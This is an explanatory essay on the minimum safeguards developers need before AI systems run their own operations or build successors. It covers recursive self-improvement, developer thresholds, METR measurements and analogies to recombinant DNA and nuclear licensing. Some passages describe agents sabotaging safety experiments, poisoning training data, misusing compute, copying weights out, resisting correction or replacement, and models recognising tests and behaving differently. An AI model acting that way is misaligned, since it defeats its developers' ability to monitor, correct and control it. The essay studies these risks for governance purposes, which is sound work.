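# The minimum governance needed before AI systems run themselves or build other machines

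## What it means for machines to manage or make themselves

AI governance is the set of laws, company rules, inspections and technical controls that people use to decide what AI systems may do. Most of it developed around models that a company trains, tests and sells access to, and it deals with what customers might do with them. A newer branch deals with AI systems that run their own operations or build other machines, including their own successors. Frontier developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable models of their time, are the closest to having such systems. People who work on the problem want to know the minimum safeguards that must exist before these companies have them.

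Self-management means that an AI system decides how it runs without a human decision each time. This covers its tasks, computing power, number of copies, instructions, spending and updates. For example, an airline's customer support system might rent extra servers on a busy Friday, start forty more copies of itself and rewrite the copies' instructions, all without any employee's approval. That system manages itself, though it has made nothing new. Machine production means that AI systems make further machines. An AI system that designs and trains a better model over a weekend, on chips and a budget that people fixed beforehand, has produced a machine while managing very little of its own operation. Neither self-management nor machine production requires anything like a will. Anthony Ohemeng-Boamah, a writer on international development, points out in the Mail & Guardian's *Should humans control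 autonomous AI?* (2026) that an AI system needs no consciousness or human-like intent to break a goal into tasks, choose actions and adapt to feedback.

Machine production has a software form, in which AI makes AI, and a physical form, in which machines make robots, chips or factories. The software form is much easier to copy. A trained model is a very large file of learned numbers, called model weights, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run another copy the same day. A second robot takes metal, motors, electricity and a place to assemble it, and a second chip factory takes years to build. The software form still depends on the physical one because models run on chips. In *When AI builds itself*, an essay on Anthropic's use of AI to develop AI, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark list chip fabrication and the growth of the electricity grid among the things that could hold progress back.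 They also think robotics might follow quickly if the software form advances rapidly. How far a physical system could get without outside suppliers depends on how many of its own parts it can make.

### How a developer makes a frontier model

Developing a frontier model begins with someone choosing a goal. For example, a company might want its next model to make fewer mistakes on day-long programming jobs. Staff then collect text, code, and worked examples of long jobs, some of which an older model may have written. Engineers write code to train the new model on this material across thousands of chips and to keep the training running when chips fail.

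In the training run that follows, the model starts as billions of numbers with random values. The training program feeds in a passage, has the model predict the next word or fragment, measures the error, and shifts the numbers very slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. It repeats this over trillions of words. A later stage gives the model practice tasks and uses the grades on its answers in much the same way, to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Staff cannot simply read off from the finished numbers how the model will behave, so they test it on problems with known answers, look for dangerous abilities and check whether it behaves as they intended.

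If the company is satisfied with the results, it releases the model, often to its own staff first. Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that made it, can start well before a public release or happen without one. In the next stage, operation, the company keeps the model running on its chips, monitors its output, and patches or replaces it.

Real projects often return to earlier steps. Anthropic divides the work into engineering (writing the code, setting up the infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, picking the next idea). By the company's account, big ideas arrive years apart, and in between people scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (February 2026), the AI policy writer Dean Ball similarly asks readers to accept that much of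 AI research comes down to software engineering, such as speeding up programs and building and testing experiments. If he is right, that helps explain why the software form has moved ahead of the physical one. Models already write software well enough that, by Anthropic's count, its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026.

### Seven decisions in one pipeline

The company with the day-long programming jobs makes hundreds of choices while developing its new model, and seven of them are enough to show who is in charge.

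| Decision | AI assists | AI does the work, a human decides | Closed loop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choose the research problem | Staff pick it, with a model's summary of past results | A model proposes ten problems; a researcher picks one | A model picks the problem |
| Write the code | Engineers write it and paste in some suggestions | Models write it; an engineer accepts or rejects it | Models write it, review it and put it to use |
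| Start the training run | Staff set it up and launch it | A model prepares the run; a manager authorises it | A model launches the run |
| Grade the result | Staff design the tests and read the answers | A model runs the tests and drafts a verdict; a researcher rules on it | The model's verdict stands |
| Change the monitoring | Security staff write the alarms | A model drafts new alarms; security staff approve them | A model rewrites the alarms |
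| Release the model internally | Staff decide from their own tests | A model assembles the case for release; an executive signs | The new model starts work once it passes another model's tests |
| Renew its compute | Staff work out the allotment and set it | A model requests more; a manager grants or refuses it | A model extends its own allotment |

Choosing the problem, writing the code, starting the training run and grading the result are part of machine production, while monitoring, internal release and compute are part of self-management. Monitoring here means the logs and alarms that let staff see what AI systems inside the company are doing, so a model that drafts new alarms is drafting ones that apply to itself. The company allots compute to a model as a certain number of chips for a certain time, and the model stops when that time ends unless somebody renews the allotment.

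Anthropic's history covers the first two grades. Until 2023 its staff wrote code and documents by hand, and for the next two years they used chatbots for short snippets, which they copied into a text editor. Now agents, which are models that can run programs and act over many steps, take on hours of work and hand parts of it to other agents, while people set the goals. A closed loop is a full cycle of design, building, testing and release in which no step needs a human decision. Anthropic's timeline includes this stage, dated "20XX?".

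A company can be at different grades for different parts of its work. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which it gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed and tested hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared findings with each other. They ran the experimental work by themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, so the research process as a whole still depended on humans.

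The middle column is the hardest to judge from outside. A researcher who picks one of ten problems from a model's list still decides, but only among those ten. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck, and a reviewer with too much to read may approve things out of fatigue. A company where this happens would be in the same column as one where the engineers read every line.

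Much of the public argument skips these grades and uses a single phrase, "recursive self-improvement", for a loop in which an AI system helps make a better one, which is in turn better at making the next. The phrase describes a method of improvement, while "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence", as the Mail & Guardian piece notes, describe levels of ability. Most of the confusion comes from the word "helps". Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* applies the phrase to any process in which AI helps build its better successor, and by that definition the loop is already running at Anthropic. Anthropic reserves the phrase for a system that designs and develops its successor fully autonomously, and says it has not reached that stage.

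Ball, by then an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, tried to clear this up in *Iron Makes Iron* (November 2026) by distinguishing weak from strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input to its own production, as when railways carried the materials for more railways. In strong recursion, a technology plans and develops its successor by itself, which as far as he knows has never happened. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had just reported that Anthropic's models were improving faster than before on "well-specified tasks". Ball suspects that people very often specified those tasks, following goals that managers had set, which would make the improvement an example of weak recursion.

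In the pipeline, the question comes down to who chooses the research problem. His answer is a suspicion, though, and "weak" is a broad category. It covers both an engineer in 2023 pasting a code snippet and a manager who approves a training run that models planned, coded and scored.

### Von Neumann and Good

In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked on how a machine could build another machine like itself. This leads to an infinite regress. The machine needs a complete description of itself, but the description is part of the machine, so it would have to contain a description of the description, and so on.

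*From Idea to Reality*, a history of the first self-reproducing machines, explains his solution, a machine with three units and a tape. The building unit builds whatever machine the tape describes, the copying unit duplicates the tape without interpreting it, and the control unit coordinates the other two. If the tape describes the whole machine, the result is a second machine with its own copy of the tape. This avoids the regress because the tape is used once as instructions and once as material to copy.

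Von Neumann wanted his machines to do more than copy themselves. Offspring inherit any change to the tape, so later machines could do harder jobs than their parents. He also suspected that a machine with too few parts can make only things simpler than itself. Above some threshold, probably in the millions of parts, each machine could make more capable ones, and the process could become explosive. He had worked out only one model in detail before he died in 1957, a grid on which a single machine and its tape took up about 200,000 cells, and nobody got a version running on a computer for another forty years. The design also left out energy and any means of self-repair. Those gaps matter little for software, since the owner of the data centre pays for the electricity and fixes the servers, but they are a large part of the problem for a robot factory.

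The argument about design, as opposed to copying, comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work designing an even better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, though he added that the machine had to be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

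The steps show that such a machine could design a better one, but leave open how much better, how fast, and how many chips and experiments it would need. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who took up Good's argument in his work on the growth of machine intelligence, notes that many people have since questioned it. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) calls the routes to rapid self-improvement "speculative hypotheses" and allows that cheap, fast improvement through software alone may never come. However, Good assumed more than he had to. A system that outdid people at AI research could start a cycle of machines designing better machines, even if it were hopeless at everything else.

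### What "minimum" means

Clymer and colleagues drew up their four-item list after a two-day workshop with 20 participants from academia, industry, civil society and policymaking. By the time AI agents automate most of a developer's research and engineering, the developer should thoroughly understand how it trains, tests and assures its systems, even as AI takes over the work, and should be able to detect AI agents inside the company misusing compute. By the time AI can dramatically speed up progress towards catastrophic abilities, the developer should also be telling its home government quickly about potentially catastrophic risks and have secured its critical software against theft, including theft by the AI systems themselves.

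A safeguard belongs on a minimum list only if leaving it out would let something go wrong that the rest of the list would not catch. The pipeline provides a way to check this. Suppose a manager must authorise every training run, but the company has no tool for detecting misuse of compute. An agent that has chips for small experiments could use them for a training run without asking the manager. The approval rule only covers runs that are submitted for approval, so the list also needs detection. Many good ideas fail this check. For example, retraining workers whom AI displaces may be excellent policy, but leaving it out would not let a model renew its own compute.

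Every item on the list is necessary, but a developer could meet them all and still release a model with a flaw that no test caught. Nobody should therefore treat a completed list as proof that a model is safe.

A threshold is a stated condition, and specified safeguards must be in place before it is crossed. A precondition is a safeguard that must exist and work before the crossing. A shutdown procedure that nobody has tried on a running system does not count as working. Clymer and colleagues treat their thresholds as communication tools that bind no one, but they call the arrival of strong AI research ability a "natural deadline" for preparing safeguards, and they estimate that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. In February 2026 Ball, in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, described OpenAI as aiming for a fully automated research workforce in about two years.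 Company roadmaps slip, but if both figures hold, most safeguards that a developer began to build that month would be late.

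## Why the safeguards have to come first

The case for building safeguards before the threshold has three premises. Safeguards take a long time to build, AI capabilities may advance faster than safeguards do, and some of the harms they guard against are irreversible. If all three are true, a developer that waits until its AI systems can run their own research will spend months or years without safeguards when a mistake could be permanent. Critics dispute each premise, and some premises have much better evidence than others.

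### What the workshop agreed on

In March 2024, scientists from several countries met in Beijing and called for a red line: no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Their statement left open what would count as approval and exactly how things would go wrong without it. The Safe AI Forum organised a workshop to discuss those questions, which led to the four-item list of Clymer and colleagues. Clymer and colleagues work at Fudan University and Shanghai AI Lab, as well as Redwood Research in California and Mila in Montreal, so the agreement extended beyond Silicon Valley, but it was still among 20 people who had chosen to attend a workshop on the subject.

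Automating research creates two kinds of risk. The first comes from automation itself, even if progress doesn't speed up. Competition pushes companies to hand most of their research to AI agents, and people see less and less of what the agents do. An agent with goals its developer never intended could falsify a safety experiment, plant something in the training data, or use chips meant for one experiment to run another. A rogue employee could direct agents to do the same.

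The other kind of risk comes from rapid improvement. Governments might not notice new abilities in weapons design or cyberattack until it is too late to prepare. Clymer and colleagues use "adaptation lag" for the delay between a new capability and the safeguards against it. The abilities could also spread if someone steals the software or an AI system copies itself to outside computers.

Each of the four items on the list addresses one of these problems. A developer that understands how it trains and tests its systems has a defence against sabotage, and one that can detect misuse of compute can catch unauthorised projects. Telling the government quickly reduces adaptation lag, and securing the software limits the spread. The thresholds attached to these items give researchers and policymakers a common deadline to debate, but they don't trigger any action automatically.

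### How long a safeguard takes

Clymer and colleagues give no source or breakdown for their figure of over two years, and it can't be true of everything on their list. In an afternoon, a developer could cap the number of chips an experiment may use. But the researchers expect that protecting model weights from the best-funded attackers will take years of concerted effort, far beyond what the leading companies do now. A government that wants the power to step in quickly may also need a new law. So the premise looks right for strong security and legal powers, which are the slowest safeguards and also the ones that deal with rapid improvement.

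AI might shorten the wait, since agents that speed up AI research could also help write monitoring tools and find security holes in servers. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, doubts that they will help alignment research (getting a system to do what its developers intend) as much as capability research. Capability research has clear scores, so an automated researcher can try thousands of changes and keep the ones that raise the score. Alignment research mostly lacks such scores. For example, nobody has a good test for whether a system is honest when it could gain by lying.

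Anthropic said that in a sample week in July 2026, safety received 6% of its computing power for AI research and development, and 12% of the part used for AI-driven work, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. If automation were useful only for capability, I would expect safety's share of the AI-driven work to be smaller than its overall share.

It was a single week, though, and a share of computing power is a poor indicator of results. Agents also can't do much about how long a legislature takes to act.

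### The delay in numbers

Suppose the length of task that AI can handle doubles every *d* months, and a safeguard takes *T* months to build. While people build it, the task length grows by a factor of 2^(T/d). If *d* = 4 and *T* = 24, the task length doubles six times, growing by a factor of 64.

| Doubling time (*d*) | Safeguard takes 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 4 times | 16 times | 256 times |
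| 4 months | 2.8 times | 8 times | 64 times |
| 7 months | 1.8 times | 3.3 times | 11 times |
| 12 months | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times |

The usual measure of task length is METR's time horizon, the time a skilled person needs for software tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. If a developer had designed a safeguard around that model and finished it two years later, and the time horizon had grown by a factor of 64, models would by then handle 768-hour tasks. METR's Megan Kinniment told IEEE Spectrum that a working month is about 167 hours, so 768 hours is between four and five months of full-time work.

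Nobody knows *d* very well. METR's figure for 2019 to early 2025 was about seven months. Lee's figures go from 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 six months later, a doubling every three months. But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. If the true value is 5 hours, the doubling time is about eight months, and the task length grows by a factor of 8 in two years. If it is 66 hours, the doubling time is under six weeks, and the task length grows by an implausibly large factor of more than 200,000. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found faster growth on three measures of capability and no acceleration on a fourth, and could not determine a precise rate.

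Critics also doubt that the measure reflects real work well. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that a program scores every task, that no task involves working with other agents, and that few penalize mistakes. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects to the 50% success rate, which is low for anything that matters. Internal OpenAI data partly support them. According to Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the length of real research task that OpenAI's models finish 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. That is a good reason to use the lower rows of the table. Even in the bottom row, models handle tasks four times as long by the time a safeguard arrives.

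All of this extrapolates task length, and danger doesn't rise in proportion to task length. A model that handles tasks 64 times as long might be no more dangerous, or it might now be able to finish a cyberattack by itself when it couldn't before. A doubling time doesn't describe that kind of single-step change.

Some safeguards also become outdated faster than others. A lock on a server room works equally well whether an AI agent's task lasts an hour or a month, but a rule that staff must read everything the agents write quickly becomes impractical as their output grows. Lermen estimates that 10,000 agents running continuously would produce about a trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) a day, roughly 10,000 times what 1,000 full-time readers could get through. Auditors could read a sample instead, but even one part in 10,000 would take up all 1,000 readers.

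### Whether the growth feeds itself

The formula treats the doubling time *d* as fixed, but if AI research speeds itself up, *d* shrinks while people are still building. Doubling every four months for one year and every two months for the next gives nine doublings, a factor of 512 instead of the 64 in the table. A common objection to acting early is that the feedback is too weak for this ever to happen.

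Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out what it would take. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI progress keeps getting faster even if the number of researchers and chips stays the same. In their model, better algorithms let a developer reach a given capability with less compute, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. Pulling the other way, each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. Progress accelerates by itself only if

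(return to research) × (research effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from better algorithms) > 1.

At exactly 1 the growth is a steady exponential. Below 1 it fizzles out unless people keep adding researchers and chips.

They set the return to research at 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, and estimate the last term at 6.5. This means one more ECI point takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency (1 divided by 6.5), so the loop sustains itself only if each point raises research effort by at least 15%.

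The economists roughly estimate a gain of 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, when studies had not established that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain from using Claude, which works out to a factor of 4^(1/16), or about 1.09, per point. The economists think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, so the true figure would be lower. However, 9% is an average over the whole period, and they think the value of a point has been rising.

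The loop might also stall for other reasons. Experiments need chips as well as ideas. Software that already runs at half its maximum efficiency can become at most twice as efficient. AI might also improve quickly on problems with checkable answers and stay mediocre at the rest. METR tested AI agents on one problem with a checkable answer, speeding up the training of a small language model. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that in the July 2026 results, the agents were better value than people only up to a budget of $3,300 at most, and the two best models achieved improvements of about 1 and 1.5 percent.

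Then in November METR published the results of 11 weeks inside Anthropic. Scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI and found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck in the next year. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%, so outsiders have to take it largely on trust. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* also reports an objection from the philosopher Toby Ord that one of the models, Mythos, came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump. After allowing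 for that, the scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast.

Anthropic staff using the newest internal model told METR they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. A doubling would meet the threshold of 15% per ECI point if the newer model scored no more than five points higher, because 1.15 to the fifth power is about 2. But these are informal polls of people judging their own work, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that research output rises less than speed at individual tasks. Anthropic was also using more compute throughout, so a faster pace there doesn't show that the loop could keep accelerating without more compute.

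The objection remains unresolved, but it weakens the case for early safeguards less than it first appears to. Task length can double every year without a feedback loop, which would quadruple it in two years. Sabotage and unauthorised projects require only that agents do the work and people stop checking it. A weak loop would allow more time for the slow safeguards, which is valuable, but it wouldn't remove the reasons for having them.

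### What nobody can undo

Most failures of AI systems are reversible. A company can roll back bad code, retrain a model that behaves badly or switch off a service. Theft of model weights is the clearest exception. Once a copy is on somebody else's servers, its developer can't recall it, and whoever has it can keep improving it. A model that was fairly harmless when it leaked might become dangerous months or years later. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the spread of capabilities can strengthen defences and keep power from concentrating in a few companies, so an irreversible leak isn't always a catastrophe.

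Sabotage during research can in principle be reversed, but with difficulty. If an agent corrupted the training data for one model, and that model then helped to train the next two, staff would have to notice the corruption, throw away months of work and start again.

Lermen considers a more extreme case, in which a system far more capable than people, with goals they didn't intend, might resist correction and prevent its own replacement. People could then no longer go back to an earlier model, retrain the system or pause it. This is a conditional argument about a system that doesn't exist yet. People who think such a system is impossible, or decades away, can reject this argument and still worry about stolen weights.

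The premise therefore holds for only a few harms, so it justifies a short list of preconditions but not settling every rule about AI in advance.

A developer that accepts all this but waits for a clear warning could lose much of the time it needs to build the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues themselves think growing automation is unlikely to catch developers off guard, provided they track things like how much code the agents write. But METR (2026), in a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, criticised the company's argument for missing the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI had fully automated it. Later findings suggest this criticism was fair. METR dated the speed-up to October 2025, when people still directed the research, and the public learned of it 13 months later. By then, half of a two-year building period would have gone by.

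### Recombinant DNA and nuclear reactors

People have set conditions on risky activities before starting them. In July 1974, eleven scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter in *Science* about recombinant DNA, the new technique of joining genes from different organisms. They asked colleagues worldwide to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and researchers largely complied. In February 1975, a conference at Asilomar in California proposed replacing the pause with containment matched to the risk, and in June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines along those lines. For some experiments, the guidelines required both a specially equipped laboratory and a strain of bacteria too weak to survive outside it, and the first approved strain took more than a year to breed.

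The guidelines came 23 months after the letter, close to the two years that Clymer and colleagues assume, even though the field was small and its leading scientists had asked for the rules. The comparison with frontier AI fails because the finances differ. The NIH paid for much of the research and could stop paying, whereas frontier developers raise their own funds. Hardly any revenue depended on the experiments, but Anthropic's draft prospectus describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of model releases as necessary to remain competitive.

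Nuclear licensing works in stages. Under the traditional American procedure, a utility needs one permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to operate it. Operators then test the reactor at low power, typically no more than 5%, before running it at full power. These conditions can stop a finished plant from opening. The Shoreham plant on Long Island ran low-power tests in 1985 but never entered commercial service, largely because state and local officials refused to take part in its evacuation plan. Some people think the licensing system worked as it should, while others see the outcome as a waste of billions of dollars.

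AI has no equivalent of testing a reactor at 5% power, which lets engineers calculate fairly well how it will behave at full power. A developer often learns what a model can do only after training it, and by then the weights exist and someone could steal them. The developer can limit the model's tools, chips and access, which is a useful kind of low-power test, but the model already has the capability.

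### Early rules and learning by use

The DNA guidelines also give evidence to people who think early rules target the wrong risk. The epidemic some scientists had feared never came, and the NIH began to relax the rules within a few years. Some of the experiments researchers had put off turned out to be safe and useful. AI rules could easily go wrong in the same way. If a 2025 law had been written to take effect at a certain METR time horizon, it would now depend on a number somewhere between 5 and 66 hours.

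A partial answer is to choose safeguards that don't depend on predicting which catastrophe will happen. Knowing which training runs are under way and protecting model weights from theft would help against a cyberattack, a biological weapon or something nobody has thought of yet. It is also easier to remove an unnecessary safeguard than to undo the harm from a missing one. A developer can drop an unnecessary alarm next month but can't get stolen weights back. This only works if someone drops the unnecessary rules, as the NIH did, and many regulators are bad at that. Early rules should probably lapse on a set date unless someone renews them.

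The remaining objection, which has a lot of truth in it, is that people learn to make safeguards by using the technology. Nobody can design a good monitor for agents that don't exist, and a safeguard that looks fine on paper may fail within a week of real use. Besides setting deadlines, Clymer and colleagues recommend strengthening controls step by step as automation grows. Reactor operators learned a great deal from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which exposed serious weaknesses in training and control-room design despite the licensing. About half of the reactor's core melted, but the industry was able to learn from the accident because the containment building, which the licence had required before anyone switched the reactor on, kept nearly all of the radioactive material inside.

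For AI, that suggests practising on weaker models, with security and a tested means of stopping them already in place. The lessons may not carry over completely because AI models, unlike reactors, can often tell when they are being tested and may behave differently. Lermen cites Anthropic's tests of Mythos, in which probes of the model's internals found signs that it recognised the test in 29% of transcripts. Its written output mentioned this in only about 1%.

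## Where the line is drawn

Developers can't have safeguards ready before a threshold unless someone has defined it, and people have defined it in at least ten different ways. The Institute for Security and Technology is a US non-profit that works with AI developers and governments. Its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* describes broad agreement that self-improving AI is a security risk, but no consensus on which signals should lead to closer monitoring or a pause in development.

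The definitions disagree partly because they measure different things. Some depend on whether people still take part, others on how much a developer relies on AI, how fast progress is, or how much harm the AI could do. All ten concern software, and none mentions robots or factories. Four cases help to compare them:

- A program tries 200 combinations of training settings, such as how far the model's numbers shift at each step, and keeps the best one. Developers have worked like this for many years.
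- A model writes 80% of the code that a company adopts, and engineers review all of it first.
- Agents choose and run experiments all week, and on Friday a manager signs a one-page summary.
- An agent renews its own servers and edits its own instructions. It trains nothing, and the model it runs on stays the same.

### Whether people take part

The Beijing red line is broader than people usually describe it. The International Dialogues on AI Safety's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says an AI system must not "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This includes making exact copies and building new systems of similar or greater ability. The line therefore covers machine production and some self-management, since it limits a system's control over how many copies of itself are running.

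The rule is also stricter than it looks. The word "able" means that a system that could copy itself breaks the rule even if it never does. "Assistance" means that a person has to help as well as agree, so a manager who approves a project and leaves the agents to finish it alone would break the rule. Copying a file is about the easiest thing a coding agent does, but a developer could still comply with the copying half of the rule through good security, because even a very clever agent can't copy weights it can't reach.

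The word "improve" is harder to define. The Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, interviewed for Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), asks how anyone would know what counts as "better", and points out that people might ask each new AI to refine the definition. If an agent rewrites its instructions so that it answers customers faster but less accurately, whether it has improved depends on the measure. The Beijing wording doesn't establish which measure applies, especially when the agent chooses it.

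The Institute for Security and Technology defines recursive self-improvement more narrowly, as an AI system becoming capable of improving its own architecture, training process or code in ways that make it meaningfully more capable, and then using the improved version to make further improvements. The definition does not mention human approval, so a loop in which people sign off every step could still qualify. *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Krystal Jackson, who directs the institute's research on AI security, discusses how to tell routine AI development from recursive self-improvement and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Looking at configurations has a clear advantage because it can distinguish between two companies that have equally good models and progress at the same speed, when only one of them lets agents launch training runs.

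### How much a developer relies on AI

Clymer and colleagues define two thresholds. A developer crosses the first, Threshold One, when giving up AI agents in its software research would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers would. Software research includes running experiments, building infrastructure and security engineering.

A company crosses this threshold when giving up its AI agents would reduce output more than laying off half its staff. If output is proportional to staff, the layoffs would halve it. If agents multiply output by *m*, giving them up would reduce it by a share of 1 − 1/*m*, which is more than half when *m* is above 2. In reality, the layoffs would probably reduce output by less than half, because the remaining staff would keep their agents and have more chips each. If the layoffs reduced output by 30%, the company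 would cross the threshold at *m* = 1/0.7, or about 1.4.

That is a fairly low bar for something the researchers describe as automating "most internal research and engineering". It also measures how badly a company needs its agents rather than how much the agents do by themselves. A software company would be worse off without its compilers, the programs that turn code into something a computer can run, than without half its engineers, even though compilers don't do research. Still, staff can answer Threshold One's question about their own workplace, and a company could check the answers by switching its agents off for a few weeks.

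OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, sets two levels for self-improvement, High and Critical. High, the lower level, resembles Threshold One. A model reaches High when its impact is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers had in 2024. OpenAI then requires stronger security controls. The company treats High as an early sign, and by then it should have made significant progress on the safety research and security needed for Critical. This wording dates from April 2025 and may change, since Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the framework.

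The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has a level for automation, which a model reaches when it can fully automate the work of any team at Google that is trying to improve AI, at roughly comparable cost. This is much more demanding than Threshold One, since "any team" includes the best one. A model that could do a team's work at ten times the cost wouldn't count.

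Anthropic once used a more modest threshold, which a model could meet either by fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company or by causing a dramatic acceleration in "effective scaling", roughly the growth in training compute after allowing for better algorithms. In March 2025 Anthropic split these two criteria into separate levels. It has since changed the wording again, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for the automation of AI research among the changes since the previous report.

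### How fast progress is

The main reason for measuring speed is that the pace of progress determines how quickly the risks from advanced models grow, as Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A speed limit also avoids arguments about which tasks count as research.

The threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains this as AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Suppose a company's models improve at 2.2 times the old pace, and half of the extra 1.2 comes from buying more chips. On a natural reading of "attributable to AI", AI has raised the pace to only 1.6 times, and the company hasn't crossed the threshold.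 Checking this requires an estimate of how fast the company would have progressed without AI.

Outsiders have little information about how much of a model's improvement comes from ideas that AI came up with. The leading companies don't systematically report this, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND.

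A pace of progress also describes a company rather than a single model. Anthropic could therefore announce in November 2026 that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models, even though its newest released model had not, according to a document dated the day before. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. Looking beyond a single model makes the results confusing, but there is a good reason to do it, because a test of one model could miss much of the self-improvement. The Institute for Security and Technology expects self-improvement to come from many small gains in models, their tools and the software that connects agents.

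A model reaches the other level in Google DeepMind's 2025 framework when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. The framework gives no number for "substantially".

OpenAI rates a model Critical for self-improvement if it fully automates AI research, which the company defines in two ways. One is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The other is a generation's worth of improvement (such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to its successor, o3) in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI's example is four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. At Critical, the company is supposed to halt further development until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level, which it hadn't yet done.

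A critique on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argues that this threshold comes too late. Six months at five times the 2024 pace would produce two and a half years of progress, which the post rounds up to about three, before the threshold counted as crossed. The superhuman researcher would also come too late as a warning, since the model would already do research better than the best people. The post also criticizes OpenAI for not defining a generation of improvement or saying how many months "several" is.

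The post is less convincing when it argues that Anthropic's doubling is a better threshold. It cites Epoch AI's estimate of the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency, which has a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, and argues that this uncertainty might hide even a fivefold speed-up. But a twofold speed-up would be harder still to detect, so the lower threshold would be reached earlier but it would be less clear when.

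The post's own proposal is based on ability rather than speed. Companies would halt when METR's time horizon reaches two months, roughly what a good researcher needs to write a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. An independent body would decide when that had happened. Two working months is about 334 hours, nearly five doublings from the 12 hours that METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. At the post's assumed 3.5 months per doubling, AI systems would reach the threshold around the middle of 2027. The post describes two months as somewhat arbitrary. A more serious problem is that, if the slowest safeguards take over two years, they would not be ready by that date even if work on them had begun when the post appeared.

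### How much harm is within reach

A fast pace isn't dangerous in itself. A company could double its rate of progress on translation without coming any closer to a catastrophe. Google DeepMind's stated worry, which Clymer and colleagues quote, is that faster progress could lead to the "unsafe attainment or proliferation of other powerful AI models". Their Threshold Two tries to measure the danger directly. AI agents cross it if they can

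- improve themselves or other AI systems quickly, for example within a year,
- to the point where those systems could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people,
- with less than 100 times the compute that frontier developers use for training at the time,
- and with no more help than a handful of people with generic technical skills.

Besides the loop in which better algorithms help agents find still better ones, the researchers describe a route that needs no new ideas about AI. Agents could learn through a fixed method that gets more effective as they improve, for instance by writing practice material, training on it, and then writing better material.

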